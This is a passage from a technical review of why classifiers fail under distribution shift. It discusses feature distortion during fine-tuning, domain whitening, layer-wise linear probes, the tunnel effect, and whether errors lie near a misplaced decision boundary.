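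The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than these accuracies. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the Living-17 features an average distance of 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images, so the target features moved 89% as far. In the theory, features in the missing directions don't move at all. Real images share many directions, and a deep network applies the same weights to all images, so a smaller difference is expected. But these distances don't show whether source and target features moved apart or in the same direction. Training the head first did reduce the movement, to about a twentieth of these distances.

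A new head can repair only some of this kind of damage. In the small example, suppose the target contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. The fine-tuned encoder gives these inputs the features 1.27 and 1, although both should produce the same output. The best new head removes only 38% of the squared error. The rest remains because the encoder has changed. If the encoder had more features, a new head might be able to correct more of the error.

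Rosenfeld and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the features, which seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' results. But Rosenfeld and colleagues trained their head on target labels, while Kumar and colleagues trained theirs only on source labels, and the two studies used different pretrained encoders. Both results could hold for the same network if fine-tuning makes the target classes easier to separate but also makes the source boundary fit them less well.

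### Does training the head first protect the features?

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives another reason why the remedy works, using an approximation in which the network's output depends linearly on small changes in its weights. Training the head first with cross-entropy makes its weights much larger, which contributes to smaller feature changes during fine-tuning. This is presumably because a large weight turns a small change in a feature into a large change in the score. The larger head weights also make the predicted probabilities less accurate, but rescaling the scores can correct this.

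Boursier and Flammarion (2026) are less optimistic in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, which studies networks that must learn a feature missing from pretraining. In their simulation, the correct output is a sum of 21 simple nonlinear units, and the pretrained network already has 20 of them. To measure distortion, they refit the output weights for the old task after fine-tuning and record the remaining error, which excludes error caused only by a mismatch between the head and the features.

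Training the head first only delayed the distortion, which eventually became comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The network's test error was low in the first epochs but then rose again. Boursier and Flammarion explain that the head initially gives the 20 known features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. Later, as the network learns the missing feature, these weights have to change, and the known features change with them. Kumar and colleagues' proof that training the head first works assumes perfect pretrained features, which rules this problem out.

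In the simulation, training the encoder much more slowly than the head caused almost no distortion. But on Living-17, Kumar and colleagues got better results by training the head first than by giving it a higher learning rate. They used source validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which may have ended it before the features were distorted much. The simulation tests on the same distribution it trains on, so it shows that fine-tuning can damage features but not how much this lowers target accuracy.

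Uneven training data can also misalign a head with its features. In federated learning, several participants train copies of a network on their own data, and a server averages the weights. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) argues that when the participants' data differ, the averaged network keeps class information that its head doesn't use properly. To test this, the paper compares a linear probe with the network's own head, then retrains that head on 200 class-balanced examples.

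In the ordinary case of a pretrained encoder and one source, if feature distortion explains the failure, then realigning the head with the features, or keeping them aligned during training, should fix it. Kumar and colleagues' results support this for new styles, subtypes and regions when the pretrained features are good and the target is far from the source.

### A shift that moves or stretches the whole feature cloud

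In the worked example, subtracting the target mean undoes the shift, and the old head works again. With many features, a shift can also stretch some directions and shrink others. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose to undo both effects by *whitening* the features of each domain e:

Σ_e^(−1/2)(φ(x) − μ_e)

where μ_e is the mean and Σ_e the covariance matrix of the domain's features. After this step, every domain has mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between features.

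Their model assumes that each input has a vector ε in a space that all domains share, and that the same rule determines the class everywhere:

ε = ε₀ + b_e, y = 1 if β*·ε + η ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, φ(x) = A_e ε

Here ε₀ varies from input to input, b_e is the domain's mean, η is noise, and the matrix A_e turns the shared vector into the features of domain e. The rule β* is fixed, but the equivalent head on the features is (A_eᵀ)⁻¹β*, which differs between domains. An encoder's features can therefore separate the classes in each domain even when no single head works well across all of them.

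Whitening can undo A_e only up to a rotation, since two matrices that differ by a rotation can give the same covariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore assume that this rotation is the same in all domains. In their model, b_e also affects the labels, so a domain with a different mean can have different class proportions. The model doesn't fit the worked example, where the features are only displaced and every label stays the same.

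When training only on source domains, nobody knows the target's mean or covariance. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (DARE) avoids the need for the mean through a constraint. It finds the head β that minimises

Σ_e E_e[ℓ(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)φ(x), y)]

subject to softmax(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)μ_e) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every source domain e

where k is now the number of classes and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The constraint requires the head to give all classes equal probability at each domain's mean, so subtracting the mean would not change the prediction. For the target covariance, DARE uses the average of the source domains' whitening matrices. (Unlabelled target inputs could supply a direct estimate.)

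Under the model, the constraint removes from β* every direction in which the source domains' means differ. This protects the head against further shifts in those directions, but it also discards any class information they contain. For example, if there were only one feature, with a mean of 0 in one source domain and 3 in another, the constraint would set its weight to zero and the head could not separate the classes.

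Whitening should make the domains' own best heads more alike, which Rosenfeld and colleagues checked with the cosine similarities described earlier. They also compared DARE with other heads on the same frozen features, all trained without target data. The table gives averages over each dataset's domains:

| Dataset | Head similarity before | Head similarity after | Accuracy, ordinary head | Accuracy, domains weighted equally | Accuracy, DARE |
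|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.63 | 0.69 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.90 | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 0.27 | 0.65 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | not given | not given | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Whitening increased the similarity on all three datasets measured, but larger increases did not come with larger gains in accuracy. VLCS had by far the largest increase and no gain, while Office-Home had the smallest increase and the largest gain. On DomainNet, most of the gain over the ordinary head came from weighting the domains equally, which DARE does in addition to whitening.

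Cosine similarity may be a poor measure of agreement between heads, because it depends on the units of the features. Two heads with weights (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the first feature is multiplied by ten, the weights that give the same predictions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Whitening changes the units of every feature, so it can raise or lower the cosine without changing how similar the heads' predictions are.

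DARE gained 0 to 3 points, far less than the 10 to 15 points that a head gained from target labels. A bad guess at the target covariance probably doesn't explain the gap. The squared error of the guess was at most 9% of the size of the true whitening matrix in eleven of the twelve cases that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured, though it was 22% for the sketches in PACS. The constraint may discard useful directions, or the shift may do more than stretch and displace the features. Still, removing either whitening or the constraint lowered accuracy in most cases, so both seem to help. The evidence covers new image domains.

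### Which repair fits which cause?

Whitening can reduce the target error as much as a new head does, or by much less. In the worked example, whitening the source and target with their own means and covariances reduces the target error from 42% to 2.3%, the same as a new head. In the example with birds and backgrounds, whitening reduces the target error only from 34% to 31%, while a new head reduces it to 16%. Each cue in that example has the same mean and variance in the source and the target, so whitening has almost nothing to correct.

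Someone with labelled target data could use this difference to look for the cause. If whitening recovers nearly as much accuracy as a new head, the shift has probably moved or stretched the features. If only the new head helps, the old head's weights are a likelier cause. To check for feature distortion, they could train a head on source data using the encoder from before fine-tuning. If that head is more accurate on the target data than the fine-tuned network, fine-tuning has made the source boundary work less well there, even if the features still separate the classes.

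## When is class information lost from the last layer?

A new head can only use class information that reaches the last layer in linear form, and some of it doesn't. The probe on PAWS failed, and so did the new head for telling cars from trucks in Dominoes. These failures don't show whether the encoder never extracted the information or extracted it in earlier layers and discarded it in later ones. Researchers distinguish these cases by fitting linear probes to the earlier layers of the same frozen network.

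A network can discard information without losing accuracy on source data. Suppose an early layer has two independent features, texture and shape, each with variance 1. Texture averages −2 for class A and +2 for class B, and shape averages −1 and +1. The later layers merge them into a single feature, 2·texture + shape, the combination that best separates the source classes. Blur then turns texture into noise with mean 0 for both classes.

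| | Source error | Error on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear head on the early layer | 1.3% | 16% |
| Best linear head on the merged feature | 1.3% | 33% |

The old boundary at 0 is still the best one for the merged feature, so a new head on the last layer cannot reduce the error. A head on the early layer could halve the error by ignoring texture. Source accuracy is the same at both layers, so it does not reveal that the last layer has lost class information.

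### Probes on every layer

Uselis and Oh looked for class information lost from the last layer in frozen, publicly available networks, on nine datasets by their count. Most were ResNets or vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another. They fitted a linear classifier to the output of every layer, first with target labels and then with source labels only.

The table shows how much the best earlier layer outperformed the last-layer features when the probes had plenty of target labels. In coloured MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts the label in training but not in the target data. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are corrupted versions of two sets of small photographs, with 10 and 100 classes. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one spurious cue, and its figure is for the worst group.

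| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | +16.8 points | +1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10-C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA | +6.3 | not given |

Uselis and Oh picked the best layer by its accuracy on the test data, which slightly favours the earlier layers. This could explain a gap of about 1 point, but not gaps of 6 or 17. The MultiCelebA figure is less certain, because a comparison with published methods in the same paper gives 79.6% for the best earlier layer and 76.4% for last-layer retraining, a gap of only 3.2 points.

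The earlier layers of a ResNet have more features than the last layer, which could by itself make their probes more accurate. In the ResNet-18 that Uselis and Oh tested on CIFAR-10-C, layer 6 has 4,096 features and the last layer has 512. When they used PCA to reduce every layer to 512 features and refitted the probes, accuracy at layer 6 fell only from 75.3% to 74.6%, still well above the last layer's 69.9%.

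Most of the loss happens between layers 6 and 7, where accuracy drops by 5 points. The final step, which apparently averages each feature over the image, lowers it by another half a point. A nonlinear probe with 512 hidden units raised the last layer's accuracy by less than a point on average, so that layer probably doesn't contain the missing information in a nonlinear form that a linear head can't use.

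Waterbirds gave a different result. With target labels, worst-group accuracy was 94.0% at the second-to-last layer and 93.9% at the last, so the last layer had lost almost nothing that a linear head could use. With source labels only, accuracy was 86.7% at the second-to-last layer and 79.4% at the last, because the source data led to a worse boundary there.

The same contrast is larger on CelebA. A source-only probe reached 82.0% on the best earlier layer and 56.0% on the last, but with target labels the gap was about 1 point. The large source-only gains are therefore not evidence that the last layer lost class information. They also depend on target labels, because Uselis and Oh used a labelled target set to choose the layer.

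Retraining on earlier layers also required fewer target labels. With at most 3% of the usual retraining data, it beat last-layer retraining by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. An experiment with few labels can therefore make the last layer seem to contain much less class information than it does.

### What does the sensitivity score show?

Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers work better because their features change less under shift. To test this, they compare training and test images of the same group, such as blond men, at each layer l:

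sens_l = |1 − D_l(train, test) / D_l(train, train)|

Here D_l is the average squared distance between the feature vectors of two images, one from each set. The score is 0 if test images are as far from training images as training images are from one another. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, rare groups had much higher scores at the last layer than at earlier ones, while the common groups' scores changed less.

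This explains the source-only results better than it explains a loss of separability. Blond men in CelebA's test set are the same kind of image as those in its training set; the target only contains relatively more of them. A high score for that group therefore mostly reflects how differently the network represents the few examples it trained on. Uselis and Oh mention that the network may have memorised these examples. A head fitted to memorised examples will classify new ones poorly, even if their features are perfectly separable.

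The score can also rank shifts in the wrong order. In the worked example with class means at −2 and +2, adding 3 to every point gives class A a score of 4.5 but doesn't change separability. Moving the means to −0.5 and +0.5 gives class A a score of only 1.1 but raises the best head's error from 2.3% to 31%.

Uselis and Oh compared histograms of individual features on clean and corrupted images. The histograms differed more at the last layer than at earlier ones, and layers with larger differences had lower accuracy. This is a correlation across layers of the same few networks, and those layers also differ in depth and number of features.

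### The tunnel effect

A possible reason for the loss is that the network has more layers than its training task needs. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) divides such a network into an extractor, whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a *tunnel*, whose layers mainly compress the result. The tunnel starts at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. This is layer 7 in VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and layer 20 in a ResNet-34.

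The *numerical rank* of the features measures their compression. It is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary noticeably, computed by counting the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In the VGG-19's tunnel, the rank falls to about 10, the number of classes. It collapses within the first 75 training steps and stays low.

A linear head on top of a purely linear layer amounts to a linear head on the layer before it. A linear layer therefore can't make classes easier to separate, and a low-rank one can make them harder to separate by removing directions the head could have used. Real layers are nonlinear, so they can improve separability, but on source data most of that improvement is complete by the start of the tunnel.

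Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes on the layers of the CIFAR-10 networks to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. In most experiments, probe accuracy peaked just before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and lost accuracy at an earlier layer. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel, and the extractor stayed at about four layers.

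These probes had to separate *new classes*, which is harder on compressed features than separating shifted images of the old ones. Learning to tell ten classes apart doesn't require a network to preserve the differences between ten others. Separating shifted images of the old classes relies on the distinctions the network has already learned, though perhaps through different cues, as in the example with texture and shape. The tunnel effect is a plausible explanation for the ResNet's losses on CIFAR-10-C, but Masarczyk and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish it.

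Uselis and Oh add some support. On corrupted images of the original classes, their ResNet-18's features were most tightly clustered by class at the last layer, but a linear probe did worse there than at layer 6. Tight clustering doesn't help when an image's features fall in the wrong class's cluster.

### Which layers need retraining?

If the last layer has lost class information, the repair has to start in an earlier layer. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared repairs at different depths by training a network on source data, then tuning one block of layers on a small labelled target set while keeping the rest frozen. The target sets ranged from 400 images for Waterbirds and CelebA to 5,000 for ImageNet-C.

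| Shift | Target | Best block to tune | No tuning | Whole network tuned | Best block only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | first | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C | first | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| New subgroups | Living-17 | middle | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| New subgroups | Entity-30 | middle | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Relabelled classes | CIFAR-Flip | last | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
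| Spurious cue | Waterbirds | last | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| Spurious cue | CelebA | last | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

CIFAR-Flip keeps the images unchanged and replaces each label y, a number from 0 to 9, with 9 − y. Every prediction that was correct becomes wrong, but the features stay the same, so retraining the head is enough. The results for Waterbirds and CelebA agree with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that the last layer is the right place to correct a model's reliance on a spurious cue.

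A network with one hidden unit shows why corruption is different. Its encoder outputs max(0, B·x), and its head multiplies this by v. The source inputs are positive and the correct output equals the input, so B = 1 and v = 1. Suppose a corruption reverses the sign of every input. The encoder then outputs 0 for all of them, so no v can recover the answers, but setting B = −1 does. If instead the inputs stay positive and the correct outputs become negative, setting v = −1 corrects the network. Changing B alone can't, because with v = 1 the network never outputs a negative number. Lee and colleagues prove versions of both results for two-layer networks.

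The paper plots the accuracy of last-layer tuning with labels on CIFAR-10-C but doesn't print the number. It does print numbers for an experiment without labels, which adapts the network by making its average prediction over altered copies of each test image more confident. Updating the last layer left accuracy at 67.8%, while updating the first layer as the images came in raised it to 75.4%. The unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that no better last layer exists, because training without labels may fail to find one.

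Lee and colleagues provide clearer evidence by tuning a CLIP vision transformer on 850 labelled images from Living-17. Tuning only the last layer raised accuracy from 65.6% to 72.6%, whereas tuning the third of four blocks raised it to 86.1%. With this much data, tuning the last layer alone could not correct most of the avoidable error.

They also damaged the network directly, by adding random noise to the weights of one block of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. Tuning the damaged block always brought accuracy back to about 92%. Tuning only the last layer gave:

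| Damaged part | Accuracy after tuning the last layer only |
|---|---|
| First block | 33.7% |
| Second block | 34.8% |
| Third block | 62.0% |
| Last layer | 91.8% |

A new head can compensate for some damage in the last block before it, but for very little in the first two blocks. This comparison isolates the effect of depth, although noise in the weights isn't the same as noise in the images.

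These experiments measure how well a repair works with few labels, which isn't quite the same as whether the last layer contains class information. Tuning the whole network could reproduce any change made by tuning one block, yet it was less accurate on all seven datasets. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen when the target sample is small. Full fine-tuning then changes the head to fit new kinds of input, and the changed head gives wrong outputs for source-like inputs missing from the sample.

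### How much error remains on corrupted images?

Results on corrupted images give a rough estimate of both parts of the target error. Uselis and Oh used only the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C, where a head fitted with target labels to their vision transformer's last layer reached 74.7% accuracy, leaving an error of about 25%. With source labels only, the best earlier layer averaged 71%, and they report that choosing the best layer improved every model by 2 to 5 points. A source head on the last layer must therefore have scored between 66% and 69%, which is a target error of 31% to 34%.

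If both averages cover the same corruptions, only 6 to 9 points of error are recoverable, roughly a quarter of the total. The network also makes some errors on clean images, so corruption isn't responsible for all of the 25% error rate. On Waterbirds, by comparison, a new head removed 18 of the worst group's 25 points of error.

The ResNet-18's remaining error is about 30%, and at least 5 percentage points of it come from the last block of layers. Lee and colleagues' lowest error on similar data is 17%, from a different ResNet with a retuned first block. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a good part of the remaining error comes from the encoder and could be avoided.

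Some class information is already lost in the images themselves, so the resulting errors can't be attributed to any layer. *Seq-to-Final* (2024), a benchmark for adapting to successive shifts, adds only a little noise to its images because strong corruption makes them impossible to classify, even for a model trained on many such examples.

Two studies from 2026 report probe accuracy for single corruptions, using encoders pretrained on other images. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on the large version of ImageNet. Probe accuracy at its best layer was 92.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 78.0% with altered contrast, about 68% with motion blur or snow, 59.8% with speckle noise and 58.2% with Gaussian noise.

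These drops may come partly from training the probes on fewer labels. The accuracies for corrupted images are all multiples of 0.05%, which suggests test sets of 2,000 images. If the other 8,000 images of each corrupted set went into training, the probes had far fewer labels than the 50,000 available for clean CIFAR-10.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is the larger study and covers 15 vision models. The table shows four models with 307 million parameters each. Each entry gives a probe's accuracy on the last layer's output, followed in brackets by the gain from probing the best place in the network instead. These probes were presumably trained on corrupted images, since the study lists each corruption as a separate dataset.

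| Pretraining | Clean | Contrast | Motion blur | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (labelled images) | 94.9% (+1.2) | 90.2% (+1.4) | 79.5% (+2.7) | 74.5% (+3.5) |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 99.0% (+0.1) | 96.1% (+0.4) | 87.4% (+1.9) | 85.3% (+2.0) |
| DINOv3 (no labels) | 98.8% (+0.1) | 95.6% (+0.1) | 87.5% (0.0) | 88.4% (+0.5) |
| AIMv2 (predicting the next part of an image) | 98.1% (+0.3) | 93.5% (+0.8) | 87.5% (+0.9) | 76.2% (+4.4) |

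This table includes no classifier trained on clean images, so it shows remaining error but not recoverable error. With speckle noise, the remaining error at the last layer ranges from 11.6% for DINOv3 to 25.5% for the ViT. Since DINOv3 separates the same images better, at least 13.9 points of the ViT's error come from its encoder. Using features from the best place in the ViT instead of the last layer removes only 3.5 of those points, so the ViT's layers probably never extracted most of the missing information.

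The study also varied corruption severity, training probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and testing them on images corrupted at levels 1, 3 and 5. As severity rose, the best place to probe moved to an earlier layer, and its advantage over the last layer grew. But because the probes were trained only on clean images, a badly placed decision boundary could produce the same trend without any loss of separability.

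### What decides whether the classes stay separable?

Whether the last layer loses class information depends most clearly on the type of shift. When only the proportions of familiar groups change, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, the classes usually remain separable in the last layer. Corruption, by contrast, changes the input to the first layer, so every later layer also receives input it wasn't trained on.

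Coloured MNIST is an exception among the spurious cues. The ResNet's earlier layers represented the digit well, and much better than the last layer did, so the later layers seem to have lost that information. Because some of the training labels are wrong, the digit's shape predicts the label less reliably than its colour does. Ye and colleagues found that ERM learns the core cue poorly under this condition.

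In networks trained on small images, depth has a large effect on how much class information remains at the last layer. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes, mostly for datasets and classes that the networks weren't trained on. On average, probe accuracy at the last layer was 89% of that at the best layer in an 11-layer VGG network, and 69% in a 17-layer one.

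Cropping and flipping the training images at random raised the share retained from 64% to 78%. Spreading a fixed 10,000 training images over more classes greatly reduced the loss of class information. The total number of images mattered much less, which agrees with Masarczyk and colleagues' results. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels by Harun and colleagues' criteria. That share depends on their choice of networks, many of which were trained on tiny images without random cropping. Among eight widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak.

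The evidence on architecture is mixed. Uselis and Oh's vision transformers lost much less class information than their ResNets, but Harun and colleagues found that the choice between convolutional networks and transformers mattered least of all the variables they examined. The smaller study by Odonnat and colleagues found that a vision transformer also lost information in its last layers, and that it lost more as the images became less like its pretraining data. After the same architecture was fine-tuned on each dataset, its last layers were the best ones. Evidently, the last layers of this architecture can keep the information if training has covered similar images.

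How a network learns from the source can matter as much. Lee and colleagues' results for Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals, depended heavily on the optimiser. When they trained CLIP's vision transformer on the source with SGD, it reached 86.2% on the new hospital. Tuning the last layer raised this to 90.1%, and tuning the first layer raised it to 95.6%. When they used AdamW with a much smaller learning rate, the network reached 96.2% without target labels, and tuning any part of it changed the result by about 1 point at most.

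Broader pretraining reduces the loss of class information but doesn't eliminate it. In the larger study by Odonnat and colleagues, the advantage of probing at the best place in the network rather than at the last layer shrank with the scale of pretraining and grew with the difficulty of the dataset. The effect of difficulty is partly unavoidable, because a probe that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

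On Quickdraw, a set of rough line drawings, DINOv3 scored 61.0% at the last layer and 68.0% at the best place in the network. Some of that difference may come from the number of features, since several of the places tested output more features than the last layer. On ordinary photographs of pets, flowers and everyday objects, the same model's last layer was within 0.1 points of the best result.

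## Do the errors sit near a misplaced boundary?

A high score from a target probe suggests that the boundary has slipped a little and that the misclassified points lie just on the wrong side of it. That picture makes three separate claims:

1. Some other linear head on the same features makes fewer errors on the target.
2. The points that the old head gets wrong lie close to its boundary.
3. Few points lie between the target classes, and this sparse gap marks where the boundary should be.

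A probe tests only whether a better head exists, but the other two claims matter for repairs. If the errors lie close to the old boundary, a small correction may fix them, and the head's low confidence will help find them. If there is a gap between the classes, someone could look for it without labels.

A better head can exist even when both of the other claims are false. Suppose the encoder produces one feature whose target values are spread evenly from 1 to 5, with class A below 3 and class B above. The old boundary is at 0, so the head classifies every point as B and gets half of them wrong. A boundary at 3 would make no errors. But every misclassified point is at least 1 away from the old boundary, and the points are as dense around 3 as anywhere else.

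### How far from the boundary are the errors?

In the worked example, the source classes are at −2 and +2 and the old boundary is at 0. How far the errors are from that boundary depends on the size of the shift. A logistic regression fitted to the source gives class B a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), so its confidence rises quickly with distance from 0.

| Shift | Best head's error | Old head's error | Share of old head's errors within half a standard deviation of its boundary | Old head's confidence in its median error |
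|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 73% | 75% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 8.0% | 58% | 84% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 42.1% | 18% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.5% | over 99.9% |

The best head does equally well at every shift. With a shift of 1, most of the old head's errors are close to its boundary. With a shift of 5, nearly all of class A lies deep inside the old head's region for class B, and the old head gives its wrong answers probabilities close to 1.

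Errors can also lie near a boundary that is already optimal. When the two classes move to −0.5 and +0.5 instead, 49% of the errors lie within half a standard deviation of the boundary, even though no other head could do better. That share is higher than at a shift of 3, where a new head would remove almost all of the error.

Points that lie near the boundary before a shift need not be near it afterwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) simulates linear classifiers and calculates the margin (a point's score under the classifier) below which the shift could cause a source point to be misclassified. The share of positively classified source points below that margin was very close to the actual error after the shift. In the worked example, the A points misclassified after a shift of 3 are those that started within 3 of the boundary, which are 82% of the class, and the 2.3% that were already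 on the wrong side. These points end up anywhere from just past the boundary to 3 or more beyond it.

During ordinary training, the boundary moves towards the errors. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tracked misclassified images across epochs and found that the boundary eventually reached many of them, which were then classified correctly but still lay very close to it. Target inputs that are missing from training don't move the boundary in this way. Delbari and Pilehvar suggest this as a reason for the errors on HANS. In their plot of BERT's features before fine-tuning, the HANS pairs and the MNLI training pairs occupy different regions, and the training loss doesn't penalise a bad boundary in the HANS region.

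### Measuring the distance in a real network

For a head with several classes, the distance of a feature vector from the boundary between classes i and j is

|(w_i − w_j)·φ(x) + (b_i − b_j)| / ‖w_i − w_j‖

One could test directly whether the errors lie near the boundary by calculating this distance for every misclassified target point and comparing it with the spread of the features in the same direction. This requires labels to identify the errors, but not fitting a new head.

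In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) use a related margin to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. They divide each class's score by the length of its weight vector and take the difference between the two largest results. In a small example, they place four classes around a circle, with the horizontal and vertical axes as boundaries, and add random noise of up to 0.5 to each coordinate. Most of the misclassified points stay near a boundary, but some move far into other classes.

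This noise is equally likely to push a point in either direction along each coordinate, so the old boundaries remain the best. The lowest possible error rises from about 7% to 14%, and to 54% when the noise goes up to 2. The errors in this example are therefore close to a boundary that isn't misplaced.

Liang and colleagues also tested their margins on real networks with corrupted photographs, camera-trap images from new places and reviews by new writers. They report that declining to answer when the margin was small worked more reliably than declining based on the standard confidence scores. This suggests that wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones, but it doesn't show that the errors are close to the boundary in absolute terms. When a test set mixes ordinary and shifted inputs, margins may also be useful partly because they differ between the two kinds.

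In the worked example with a shift of 3, distance from the boundary helps a little in ranking errors, even though most of the misclassified A points are not close to the boundary. If the head declines to answer on the 20% of points nearest its boundary, its error on the remaining points falls only from 42% to 35%, compared with a fall from 2.3% to 0.1% without a shift. Declining still helps after the shift because class B is now centred at 5, even further from the boundary than the misclassified A points.

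*Neural collapse* is the tendency of each class's features to gather, late in training, around a mean that lines up with the head's weights for that class. In 2025, Chen, Du and colleagues concluded that shifted features stop lining up with those weights. Alignment measures direction, so a badly aligned point can still lie at almost any distance from the boundary.

### Is it enough to move the boundary in parallel?

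Changing only the head's biases moves the boundary without tilting it. This completely fixes the worked example but hardly helps in the earlier example with birds and backgrounds, where the best bias change lowers the target error from 34% to only about 32%. Setting the background weight to zero lowers it to 16%.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, tested two repairs on networks trained by ERM. One retrains the head on frozen features. The other keeps the old head but gives it a separate threshold for each value of the spurious cue:

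predict "waterbird" if s(x) > t_a(x)

Here a(x) is the background, and a validation set determines the two thresholds. Menon and colleagues found that the subgroups' scores were consistently shifted relative to one another. Both repairs were competitive with methods that change how the network is trained. After correction, larger networks could also have lower worst-group error, so increasing network size need not harm accuracy on rare groups.

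In the bird example, where the source head's score is 2φ_core + 2.94φ_spu, a threshold of +2.94 over water and −2.94 over land cancels the background's contribution exactly. The head then predicts a waterbird whenever 2φ_core is positive, and the error falls to 16%. The two thresholds move the boundary parallel to itself in opposite directions, and no single shift can achieve the same result, so the success of separate thresholds isn't evidence that one common shift would be enough. Choosing the right threshold also requires knowing the background of every test image, whereas a retrained head needs group labels only while it is being fitted, if at all.

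HANS allows a test of a common threshold. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and varied the probability of entailment above which the model answers "entailment". Raising this threshold from 0.5 to t has the same effect as subtracting ln(t/(1 − t)) from the entailment score. For example, raising it to 0.99 is equivalent to subtracting 4.6.

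They found that BERT could distinguish entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs, but only with a very large threshold. If most of the wrong answers had scored near 0.5, a threshold slightly above 0.5 would have been enough. BERT must therefore have been confident about many of them, which agrees with Delbari and Pilehvar's finding that HANS points lie inside the entailment region. In this case a better boundary exists, but a large share of the errors don't lie near the old one.

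Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT a second time, on the 63,390 MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model had forgotten during training or never learned. In these pairs, high word overlap no longer indicates entailment. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, compared with 63.6% after a second round on the same number of random pairs. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%.

After the second round, the best threshold on HANS was 0.5, so 70.5% is about the highest accuracy any single threshold can achieve with this network. Delbari and Pilehvar's probes reached 95.6% on the features of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. If the two encoders separate HANS about equally well, closing this gap of about 25 points would require the head to weight the features differently. The true figure could be smaller, because the second round also changed the encoder and the probes may have learned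 HANS's sentence patterns.

The same second round didn't improve results on the stress tests. The probes suggest that a better boundary exists for some of those tests too, but the correction that helps on HANS evidently doesn't move the boundary for them.

Moving the threshold can raise accuracy even when the features don't separate the classes. BERT's accuracy on 677 PAWS question pairs was 34.5%. If it had labeled every pair a paraphrase, raising the threshold until it rejected every pair would have increased accuracy to 65.5% without distinguishing any of them. HANS doesn't have this problem because its two classes are equally common, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%.

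### Are the errors confident?

In the worked example, larger shifts produce more confident errors, but real networks often become less confident. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions with the best constant answer, which is the same for every input and minimises the average training loss. For a classifier, this answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set.

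A small model, trained to tell the test inputs from the training inputs, measured the size of each shift. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant answer. The trend held across eight datasets, including corrupted images, sketches, Office-Home and Amazon reviews. Adversarial inputs were an exception.

Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the features moved away from the main directions used by the next layer's weights. The product of weights and features shrank in the later layers, and the biases, which don't depend on the input, began to dominate the output. When they set the features of a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the best constant answer.

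Classes can remain separable even when the classifier's confidence is low. Suppose 90% of the points in the worked example belong to class B, in both the source and the target. The source head's score is then 4x + 2.2, and its boundary is at −0.55. Now suppose the shift shrinks every feature to a tenth of its value. Class A ends up around −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the source head labels practically all of it B, typically with about 80% confidence. The source head is wrong on 10% of all points, while the best head is wrong on only 1.2%, the same as on the source.

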